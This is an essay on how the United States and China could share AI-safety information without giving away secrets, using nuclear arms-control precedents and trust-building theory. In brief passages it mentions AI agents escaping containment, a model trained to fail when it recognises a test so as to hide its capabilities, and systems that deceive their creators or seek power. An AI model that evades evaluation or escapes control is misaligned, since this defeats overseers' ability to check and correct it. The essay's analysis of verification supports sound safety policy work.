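In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet weapon launched by accident or by a rogue officer might well have hit the United States or an ally. The locks reduced that risk without making the weapons more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away the design of the weapons.

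Ding also looked at cases where such help failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter. Experts can explain a simple device in general terms, but for a complicated one they have to work closely together, and each side risks exposing more.

The United States did not have the same success with China and Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's military to keep weapons at higher readiness, raising the total risk. A leader therefore gains from sharing a safety method when the accidents it prevents matter more than the secrets it exposes, the strength it gives the rival and any extra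 risks the rival takes because it feels safer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the precedent to AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that all states have a reason to spread solutions because a misaligned system could harm everyone. That is plausible for a method that stops AI agents from escaping containment, since an agent that escaped in one country could attack networks in another. But many alignment methods are complicated and closely tied to how a company trains its models, so sharing them may be more like the difficult cases Ding describes than like explaining a lock.

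### When safety methods also improve performance

RAND's main objection is that safety methods often also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make it follow any set of values, including a rival government's. A test for hacking skills can help engineers train those skills. Interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. A military may also be more willing to deploy a system once it seems controllable, even if it is still unreliable.

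RAND accepts that there is some truth in the argument that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This is a stronger argument for keeping new methods secret than for refusing to discuss old ones, such as the basic technique of learning from human feedback, which has been public for years.

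The wider worry has some empirical support. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general ability. But a more able model may do better on a safety test even if nobody has worked on its safety. The result shows that many tests at the time did not separate safety from ability well, but it leaves open how much a rival would gain from learning a particular safety method.

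RAND's preferred subjects, which include risk management procedures, "red lines" for dangerous abilities and incident reporting, are close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND concedes that discussing even these subjects could encourage a rival to use AI more boldly, though it would at least not leak the most sensitive technical details.

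*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* suggests common fields for incident reports, such as a description of the incident, the systems involved and the severity of the harm. States reveal almost nothing by agreeing on these fields, but once they fill them in after a real accident, a rival learns which system failed and perhaps how to make it fail again, unless the parties find ways to share information without giving away secrets.

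*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China go further and exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on the abilities of models inside their companies. Sharing the locations would probably reveal less, since large data centres are hard to hide, although a list would help anyone choosing targets. The updates would help each government judge whether the other was close to building a dangerous system, but they would also show which country was ahead and by how much. Both countries may want to hide that gap, especially the one behind.

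## Ways to share information without giving away secrets

A government can usually tell a rival some things while keeping others secret. It can limit what its officials say, agree on what inspectors may see, or build a machine that measures something secret and reports a single fact about it. Officials can adopt rules for speaking within days and at almost no cost, but machines take years because each side has to trust a device that the other may have tampered with.

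### Rules for speaking and writing

The simplest way to protect secrets is to script what a delegate will say and have intelligence, defence and trade officials remove anything sensitive before the meeting. The script fails when somebody asks a question it does not cover. Anatoly Dobrynin, long the Soviet ambassador in Washington, described the problem at a 1994 conference whose transcript is at the National Security Archive. Moscow would instruct him to inform the Americans of its position and not to compromise, without telling him what it was really interested in. A diplomat who knows so little can reveal little, but also can't clear up a misunderstanding. Two governments could ease this problem by exchanging their questions a few weeks ahead, so that each has time to clear real answers.

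Delegates can also say at the start what they are not asking for. Another document at the National Security Archive records talks on the control of nuclear forces near the end of the Soviet Union, in which a speaker noted that the American side was not proposing an exchange that would touch on state secrets. The two delegations then told each other that a civilian headed each chain of command, which they could safely disclose.

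Under a rule of non-attribution, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not say who said it. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, used an informal version of this rule. The chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, did not want to explore ideas himself with his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, so he chose two of his staff to do it with Smith's right-hand man, Raymond Garthoff. Moscow could disown the two if it disliked something they had said. Garthoff described the arrangement in an oral history for ADST, an association that interviews retired American diplomats. It protected the speakers more than the information, because Garthoff still reported the conversations to his delegation and to Washington.

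William Van Cleave, who had advised the same delegation, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972 that these private conversations risked becoming a one-way flow of information from the American side. In the same testimony, published in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973), he complained that American negotiators treated any hint of Soviet agreement as a concession that deserved another in return.

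Both sides can keep the record of a meeting unpublished. Smith and Dobrynin agreed before SALT that the talks would be private and that nobody would brief the press. According to Wheeler, in *International Security Negotiations*, both sides kept to this apart from some notorious leaks in Washington, and the Americans' discretion helped convince the Soviet delegation that the Americans were serious. An unpublished record keeps information from journalists and other countries, but not from the rival, which has its own copy. Legislators also find it hard to judge what their officials gave away when they can't see the record. A closed hearing partly solves this. Van Cleave testified in private, and the Department of Defense reviewed the transcript before the Senate printed it with at least one passage deleted.

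A government can describe its testing methods without revealing the results. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that American and Chinese officials do this by exchanging testing protocols, adversarial testing methods and ways of making models safer. Neither side would adopt a practice in return for a concession, so neither would need proof that the other had adopted it. This approach does not work when the method itself must stay secret, as may be the case with a technique that draws out more of a model's hacking ability.

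Using the other side's published terms also reveals little. An American official who discusses a Chinese AI standard under the standard's own headings gives away nothing about American intelligence and avoids an argument over translation. But borrowed terms can carry the other side's assumptions. Van Cleave complained that American negotiators had accepted the Soviet term "forward-based systems". The term covered American weapons stationed within reach of the Soviet Union but left out Soviet weapons of similar range, so anyone who used it conceded part of the argument.

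### SALT: American numbers for Soviet weapons

In the SALT talks, one side supplied most of the numbers as well as the words. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported that Smith described America's nuclear forces in detail, including 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, and that his candour probably surprised the Soviet delegates. The Soviets did not offer similar detail in return. Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, a transcript from the 1994 conference, records Dobrynin's account that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to give a figure for Soviet weapons, then confirmed it or sometimes added or subtracted a little.

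The American figures came largely from satellite photographs, which, as Wheeler explains, had made Washington confident of its counts of Soviet missile launchers. The arrangement let Moscow negotiate without volunteering anything, but both sides still revealed information. Soviet intelligence could infer how well the satellites worked from the figures the Americans read out, and the Americans learned where they had miscounted when the Soviets corrected them.

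The figures also reached Soviet civilians, even though the Soviet military kept such information from them. According to an often-told story about the early sessions, Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of staff of the Soviet armed forces, took an American delegate aside and objected to the Americans' discussing Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, saying that such matters concerned only the military.

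Dobrynin's memories make the story easy to believe. He used "Backfire", the Western name for a Soviet bomber, in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know its Russian name, and he first saw a photograph of the aircraft in an American magazine. He once asked whether diplomats in the talks could visit a factory or an airfield to see the weapons they were negotiating about, and found that this was impossible. If a Soviet officer told him that one missile was equivalent to five of another type, he had no way to dispute it. A deputy foreign minister led the Soviet delegation, but Western analysts also thought that the Foreign Ministry handled the diplomatic side of SALT and not strategic and technical questions about weapons, as Wolfe (1977) reported in *The Military Dimension in the Making of Soviet Foreign and Defense Policy*.

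In the SALT II agreements of 1979, each government declared how many weapons it had in each main category, so Dobrynin exaggerated when he said that the Soviet side never gave a figure for its nuclear arms. By the mid-1980s, American negotiators interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation* found Soviet civilians much better informed about American weapons than they had been earlier, though the American delegation still tended to know more about both arsenals.

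The United States and the Soviet Union were able to sign agreements in 1972 with one side using the other's numbers, but this did less to help them understand each other. Van Cleave thought the Americans had learned very little about Soviet doctrine, and described the talks as closer to an American monologue than a dialogue.

Talks on AI could cause the same kind of embarrassment that Ogarkov faced. Some delegates, such as foreign ministry officials or company engineers, may not have clearance to hear what a rival knows about their own country's military software. Delegations could avoid this by telling each other beforehand which items they want to discuss only among people with clearance.

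### Agreed limits on what a rival may see

When a rival wants to check assurances for itself, negotiators need a rule about how much it may see. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying that treaty, calls one such rule "relevance". To verify the treaty, the United States needed to know only about the features of Soviet forces that the treaty covered, which was much less than its military intelligence wanted to know.

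The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains detailed rules for protecting the confidential information that governments share. Under its confidentiality annex, the organisation that runs the convention may require only the information it needs for its work. Governments mark how sensitive their declarations are, staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission can hear disputes over leaks.

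Managed access protects secrets inside the buildings. A state that suspects a violation can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host negotiates with the inspectors over how they will see the site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. A company could then show that a tank held no known nerve agent without revealing the recipe for a new pesticide. If the host restricts what the inspectors can see, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

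An analyser restricted in this way can miss a weapon that nobody thought to list. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The most demanding form of managed access is also untested outside exercises, since no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory but limited what they could see by restricting the sensors. Ordinary cameras could show detail no finer than about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study how either is built. Bucknall and colleagues describe two further safeguards. The host country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or it could supply an aircraft of its own. It also had about three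 days' warning of a visit, enough time to move or cover what it wanted to hide. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after long disputes over restrictions on flights.

Data from missile tests are harder to divide into relevant and irrelevant. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground, and a rival that records them can learn a good deal about the weapon. In the SALT II talks, the Soviet side promised not to encrypt any data that the treaty's provisions covered. An American negotiator recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets then refused to write the data Washington wanted into those provisions. The memoir calls the arrangement, which the Americans accepted in December 1978, a "Catch 22". Sharing only the data a treaty covers protects secrets well, but it gives each side a reason to keep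 the treaty's wording narrow.

Under New START, the American–Russian treaty in force from 2011, each country shared data from the same number of missile launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to include. The cap kept most tests private. The main weakness was that each country could withhold the tests its rival most wanted to see. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

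A capped exchange might suit AI better than a rule of relevance, because negotiators would not have to agree on which features of a model matter. Each government could, for example, choose three safety tests to describe each year.

### Machines that report a single fact

An inspector can confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal a lot about the warhead's design. An information barrier allows the measurement to be made without anyone seeing it. The detector and a simple computer sit inside a shielded box. The computer checks, for instance, whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It then lights a green or red lamp and erases the data.

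The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Designers therefore use parts simple enough for both sides to examine. They can also build several identical boxes, so that the inspector can pick some at random to take apart while the host keeps the one that measured the warhead. American, Russian and international experts worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No arms treaty has yet used such a box to verify warheads.

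Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the inspector is allowed to keep changing the question. Suppose an object contains between 0 and 8 kilograms of plutonium. The inspector asks whether it contains more than 4 kilograms, then asks about 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten answers the inspector knows the mass to within 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to agree on the threshold and the number of questions before they start measuring.

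In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tried out measuring equipment at each other's nuclear test sites. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

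The Americans favoured a method that used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. A cable that close might also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the equipment had to block them.

Wheeler records that the two governments signed detailed verification protocols in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The experiment probably does not deserve all the credit, since relations were improving quickly at the time. Two carefully prepared explosions also could not show that either government would be honest about the next one. But the scientists learned whether their instruments worked on explosions that both governments had chosen to expose, while the rest of each weapons programme stayed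 secret.

### What exists for AI and what is still a proposal

Governments could immediately use a cryptographic tool called a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without showing them. A hash function turns any file, from a one-page memo to a whole AI model, into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The file's owner gives the fingerprint to a rival now. If the owner later reveals the file, the rival computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match.

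The owner needs to add a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise a rival could guess a short secret. If the file held only a score from 0 to 100, the rival could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

Hash functions have been in everyday use for decades, but a commitment proves only that a file has not changed. The file may have been false from the start, or its owner may refuse to reveal it. Even a small update to an AI model changes its fingerprint, and a matching fingerprint does not show that a military actually uses that model.

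A neutral secure facility would let two states test an AI model without revealing the model or the test questions to each other, much as an information barrier lets inspectors check a warhead without seeing its design. One state would bring the model and the other would bring the questions. Guards from both would seal the building, and computers with no outside connection would run the test. Only an agreed result would leave, such as whether the score passed a set threshold, and the two teams would destroy the computers' memory together. Washington and Beijing have not announced any plan for such a facility.

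Some commercial processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, then issue a signed statement of which program ran. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that used this method to run standard tests on an openly available model. The same year, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several of the leading designs with cheap equipment. A state that hosted the computers would have that access, so the processors are better suited to companies that partly trust each other than to military rivals.

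Testing a model, unlike weighing plutonium, also lets the owner hide its AI capabilities. The owner could train the model to fail when it recognises a test, or bring a weaker model than the one it uses at home. An accurate result for the tested model would then be misleading about the country's capabilities.

Other researchers are working on proofs about how a developer used its computers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of proving that a model was trained on a particular dataset, which reveals less than a full account of its training data. In one proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and hands over a fingerprint of each. An inspector later picks random stretches of the training, and a computer that both sides trust reruns them to check whether each copy leads to the next. If the developer had faked 5% of the stretches and the inspector checked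 50, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Repeating the work requires the model and its training data, so it would have to happen somewhere secure. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. Researchers have produced such proofs for running models of modest size, but making one takes far more computing than the original calculation, so proving how the largest models were trained is not yet practical.

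None of these proofs can reveal a data centre that a state never declared. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a back-up. In 2025, they described methods for verifying computing use as nascent and said the equipment would have to withstand physical tampering. Some of the designs they cite do not depend on the details of the chips, so the host might not have to explain how its chips work.

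### Comparing cyber tests without showing them

Suppose states A and B each test whether AI models can break into computer networks, and each suspects the other's tests are too easy. Neither will share its test questions, its models' scores or the weaknesses it found. They could still use existing tools to compare their methods.

Experts from the two countries would first write a blank form together, using terms that both governments have already published. Each government would fill in the form, clear it with its own agencies, add a random number and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. The two would exchange fingerprints first and forms the next day, so that neither could revise its answers after reading the other's.

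| Question on the form | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts does the model get at each task? | Five | One |
| How long may an attempt last? | Ten hours | One hour |
| Do testers use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests? | Yes | No |
| How do testers make sure the model has not seen the tasks before? | They write new tasks every year | No answer |

The first row alone could explain why the two governments disagree about a model. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a typical task on each attempt, B will see it solve about 20% of the tasks. A, which gives it five attempts, will see it solve 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. If both countries treat 50% as the danger line, A would restrict the model and B would release it. The experts can work this out without naming any real model, question or score.

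They could then try both methods on something harmless, much as the scientists did in 1988. Together they would build a small mock network with a few deliberate flaws. Each state would use it to test the same model, one that anybody can download, and report only whether the model scored above or below the line. If the answers differed, the experts would check the forms to find out why. They would not use the network again, since both sides would now know its flaws.

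In the meetings, experts would speak without attribution, using notes that list the follow-up questions they are allowed to answer. The governments would publish only the blank form and keep the completed ones private.

Some information would still leak. Ten hours per attempt hints at how much computing power A is willing to use. B's missing answer suggests either that it has no check or that the check is sensitive. B might also use A's methods to build better hacking tools.

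The larger weakness is that the form depends on honesty. A government embarrassed by its tests could describe better ones, and the fingerprint would show only that its account had not changed. The exercise with the imaginary network would make lying harder, because B would have to carry out the method it claimed to use, but it would not show that B uses that method on its own models.

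## Who takes part, and in what order subjects are taken up

Governments choose delegates partly to suit the agenda, and the delegates then steer the talks towards subjects they can settle. For example, two governments can compare their cyber tests only if a delegate knows how the tests work. A diplomat could hand over State A's form but probably could not explain why its testers allow a model five attempts. An engineer could explain the rule but not promise that the testers will keep it next year.

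### Delegates and the questions they can answer

After an accident like the one with the power grid, the damaged state might ask whether the other side's software stops automatically when it loses contact with its operators. An engineer could answer that. It might also ask who can order the software switched off in the middle of the night, which a military officer should know. Only someone close to the political leadership could promise to leave power grids alone, and a request for easier access to technology as compensation would have to go to trade officials. Diplomats can negotiate the wording of all these answers, but they have to refer most of the questions to their governments.

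When the two delegations have different expertise, each may ask for things the other cannot give. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that when the two sides met in Geneva in 2024, the American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese foreign policy experts wanted export controls lifted.

The ministry in charge can also affect which subjects are linked. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks of September 2026 as part of its trade consultations with the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who discuss tariffs and AI in the same week can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other more easily than separate teams could, which is a drawback if their governments want to keep the subjects apart.

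### When company experts attend

David Edelman of MIT explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast transcript, that "intergovernmental" in UN talks generally means companies and civil society are not invited. Excluding them suits talks on AI less well than talks on nuclear weapons, which governments built.

Company experts can say whether a proposed test would work and how long it would take. They can also protect secrets. Singer wants American officials to work closely with AI developers so that talks about testing do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or sensitive information. An official without technical training may not notice that answering a harmless-sounding question about how testers prompt a model would expose a valuable method.

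Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent unofficial talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military. They argue that this narrows the talks to geopolitics, and that including scientists and company experts would shift the discussion towards technical problems such as safety benchmarks. But their examples of possible joint research, algorithmic bias and deepfakes, are not closely related to the accidents that could start a war. A meeting of engineers might therefore be productive without covering the most dangerous subjects.

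Companies also have their own interests; a chip maker, for example, may want to discuss sales. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records an unofficial dialogue in Beijing that included people from industry and covered semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The organisers had set it up to discuss the digital economy, so it does not prove that industry put chips on the agenda, but it suggests that chips would be hard to exclude if companies took part.

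Governments could invite company experts for particular items, such as test methods, and ask them to leave before the discussion turns to military conduct or trade. This would give the experts less influence over the agenda, but they might be absent when a diplomat agrees to something that cannot be done.

### How private experts try out a subject

Officials take a risk when they propose a new subject, because the other side may treat the proposal as a concession or leak it. Private experts can raise the subject first in Track 2 talks. Edelman, who has worked in government, told Brookings that governments keep "total deniability" about what the experts conclude. He also said officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies.

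DefenseScoop describes how one group of American and Chinese experts narrowed a subject in this way. The Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, according to a former senior American official in the group. The experts then acted out a case in which a weapon from one of two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, killed a pilot from the other because of an algorithm's mistake. They quickly saw that nobody would believe the killing was a mistake unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency, and a principle such as "use AI responsibly" would not have helped.

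The group then discussed testing standards and how a country should investigate an accident when it will not let its rival's investigators in. One idea was that the owner should keep the weapon out of service until it had found and fixed the cause. By then the experts had turned "military AI" into a subject officials could negotiate.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy grew out of a session on AI at a Beijing conference in July 2019. The two institutions held the first round that October. They had held 11 by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

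Members described their methods in a Brookings webinar, transcribed as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Kahl leads the American team, whose other members have included Chris Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian described a pool of more than 20 experts who meet among themselves between rounds, even if they do not all attend.

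The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds they exchanged memos on subjects such as the ways AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things they did. A military that believes its rival does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners itself, and the memos weakened that reason.

Schneider wrote scenarios that did not reveal which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, she also put Americans and Chinese on the same team. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenario instead. Schneider noticed that the differences between the two sides' scenarios showed what each side feared most, which is useful to know before drafting an agenda.

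The dialogue's main publications are its two glossaries. The members took encouragement from the example of the five major nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after about ten years of difficult discussion.

Organisers also connect their work to Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the two teams had agreed on the principle before the presidents endorsed it. The order of events fits his account, but the American government had already adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so American officials did not need the dialogue for the idea. They may have learned from it that China might agree, which would be a smaller but still valuable contribution.

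A participant in the other series told DefenseScoop that the November 2023 summit probably would not have produced a result on AI without Track 2 talks, because officials had to feel comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. The American members of that group also met Pentagon officials before their 2024 round in Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. Officials were evidently listening, but it is harder to tell whether they changed their plans, since these accounts come from participants, who naturally hope that their work mattered.

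### The scientists' dialogue

Scientists dominate the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Signatories of its statements include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from Western universities and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. The group met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

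Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, the scientists have issued public statements from the start. At Oxford they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Wasil and Durgin record. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the Venice proposals, which would require developers to show their own governments that a system will not cross those lines. An international body would coordinate the national authorities, and experts would set up incident reporting.

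There is little public evidence that either government acted on these statements. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of the Venice proposals, but several other groups, including the 2023 workshop that OpenAI co-hosted, had also suggested incident reporting. The scientists may have had more effect on which worries officials consider respectable. Singer thinks recognition of extreme risks was one-sided in 2024 but no longer is, though he credits Chinese laboratories' own safety tests and does not mention the dialogues.

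### Whether Chinese experts speak for themselves

Sceptics object that a Chinese "private" expert may not be private in the American sense. Tsinghua is a state university, and a scholar there who strays far from official policy takes a risk that a scholar at Brookings does not. If the Chinese participants deliver approved positions while the Americans think aloud, information flows mostly one way, which was William Van Cleave's complaint about the private conversations in the SALT talks. One American participant assumes that someone at every meeting is assigned to collect information on the visitors.

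That participant told DefenseScoop that this was acceptable, because the Americans wanted their message to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report would get it there faster. An expert who repeats the official line can also be useful to a negotiator, since that expert's agreement is better evidence of what Beijing would accept than an independent thinker's. The Americans have ties to their own government too, as many are former officials who talk to their old colleagues.

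This reply works for sending messages, but less well for learning what the other side thinks. The Brookings webinar suggests where the limits lie. Lu Chuanying, stressing that he spoke only for himself, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Xiao said that some Chinese scientists firmly believed the opposite. But when a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military, and that the Americans were still waiting for China to publish policies like those the United States had already published.

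Chinese experts seem to speak most freely on questions the state has not yet settled, so Track 2 talks may be more useful for exploring new subjects than for learning China's position on old ones.

### Osgood: begin with small steps

Once the experts have found possible subjects, one state has to make the first move. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps on its own. It announces each step and its timing in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to do something in return, without specifying what. The steps should be easy to check and must not weaken the state's ability to defend itself. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival tries to take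 advantage, the state resists and then goes back to small steps.

Negotiations often stall because each side refuses to move until the other agrees to an equal concession, and Osgood wanted to avoid this. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained too. The hotline agreement followed within two weeks, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence resembles Osgood's method, but the governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides only eight months earlier.

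### Kydd: a step that a cheat would refuse

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a first step builds trust between rivals only if an untrustworthy state would probably refuse to take it. He defines a trustworthy state as one that prefers to return cooperation, and an untrustworthy state as one that prefers to exploit it. Either kind will make a friendly gesture if it gives up little by doing so.

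Suppose state B thinks there is a 50% chance that state A is trustworthy. A would gain 5 units if B relaxed its guard. A can choose among several steps, each of which would harm A more if it is secretly planning to use drone exercises as cover for an attack.

| A's step | Cost if trustworthy | Cost if untrustworthy | Who would take it to gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General promise of good conduct | 0 | 0 | Both |
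| Notice of one exercise | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| Notice of every exercise for a year | 2 | 8 | Only a trustworthy state |
| End to all exercises | 7 | 20 | Neither |

B should still put the chance that A is trustworthy at 50% after hearing the promise or receiving a single notice, because an untrustworthy A would have done the same as a trustworthy one. After a year of notices, B can conclude that A is trustworthy, because a trustworthy A gains 5 − 2 = 3 by sending them, while an untrustworthy A would lose 3. Ending all exercises would be even more convincing, but no state would do it for a gain of 5.

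Real signals are less clear. If one untrustworthy state in five would send the notices anyway, B's estimate rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. It is also hard for B to judge how much A gave up, and B may believe it was very little.

Kydd's argument is compatible with Osgood's small steps, but it affects when B should respond. Suppose A sends notices one at a time, at the costs in the table. After eight, a trustworthy A has lost 4 and an untrustworthy A has lost 8. If B relaxes only after the eighth, only a trustworthy A would send them all, because an untrustworthy A would lose more than the 5 it gains by fooling B. If B relaxes after the third, an untrustworthy A has lost only 3, so it can fool B and come out 2 ahead.

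In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders planning to invade the West would have wanted to keep those tanks, so the announcement was much harder to dismiss than his earlier speeches about peace.

### What a promise of human control can do

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons seems to fail Kydd's test. A state gives up almost nothing by making it, and outsiders can hardly check whether it is kept. Even a government planning a war would want its own leaders, not a computer, to decide when to launch, so the promise is weak evidence about whether a state is aggressive.

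The promise is easier to rely on because each government already has a selfish reason to keep control of its own missiles, so neither needs to trust the other's good intentions. Stating the principle can still help, because it shows the rival that the danger is understood and gives officials on both sides an approved subject for further talks. A public statement may also make it a little harder for a later government to change course quietly.

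A promise about other weapons is more demanding than the nuclear one, because a state that promised not to let drones fire without human approval might give up a real military advantage. In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests extending human control to other strategic systems, with Track 2 talks to work out the definition and scope. Such a promise would be more informative than the nuclear promise if the other side could see whether the state kept it, but with software it often could not.

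Governments could back an easily made promise with visible effort. They might, for instance, invite foreign officers to an exercise where people must approve each simulated strike. The visitors could not be sure that the host would fight the same way in a war, but the host would have spent time training its forces to do so.

### Starting from leaders or from officials

Leaders can authorise subjects that officials would not dare to raise. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says a "green light from the top" is especially important in China. Leaders' meetings also create deadlines. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold AI talks, they knew they would meet again in September. Ryan Hass, who has worked on China policy in the White House, told Brookings that this set an expectation of progress before then.

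But leaders usually approve a topic and leave its content to others. Biden and Xi did so in November 2023, and Hass calls the official meeting that followed "shambolic". He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Officials who start the process themselves can settle such differences before anybody announces a meeting. But these officials cannot offer much, and a superior who never asked for the work can easily drop it.

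The two routes can be combined. Experts try out a subject, officials turn it into a short list with agreed limits, and leaders approve the list and a date for reporting back. This takes longer than a summit announcement, and a leader who wants a quick success may not wait.

For the first official meetings, Chan suggests "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including some that are already public. By Kydd's test, this would be weak evidence of trustworthiness, since an untrustworthy state could discuss public incidents without giving anything up. It would still let officials practise using the channel and find out whether they mean the same thing by "incident". Those are good reasons to put it first, as long as nobody takes a friendly discussion of public cases as proof of good intentions.

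### Meeting dates fixed in advance

If talks have no schedule, somebody has to propose each meeting. This is awkward after a crisis, because critics at home may call the proposal weak. If the date is already fixed, a government that wants to stop the talks has to cancel the meeting.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. They did so in 2009, five weeks after the Mumbai attack, although India had suspended its composite dialogue with Pakistan. American and Soviet naval officers also kept meeting yearly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

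The New START treaty required a joint American and Russian commission to meet at least twice a year unless both countries agreed otherwise. A session was due to open in Cairo on 29 November 2022, but Russia, then at war in Ukraine, called it off the day before. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty less than three months later.

The difference may be partly due to what each date required. Indian and Pakistani diplomats hand over a list in each capital, without having to host a visit or agree on an agenda. A meeting is more visible, and a government that wants to show anger can cancel it. Fixed dates therefore protect talks better against neglect and embarrassment than against a deliberate decision to break them off.

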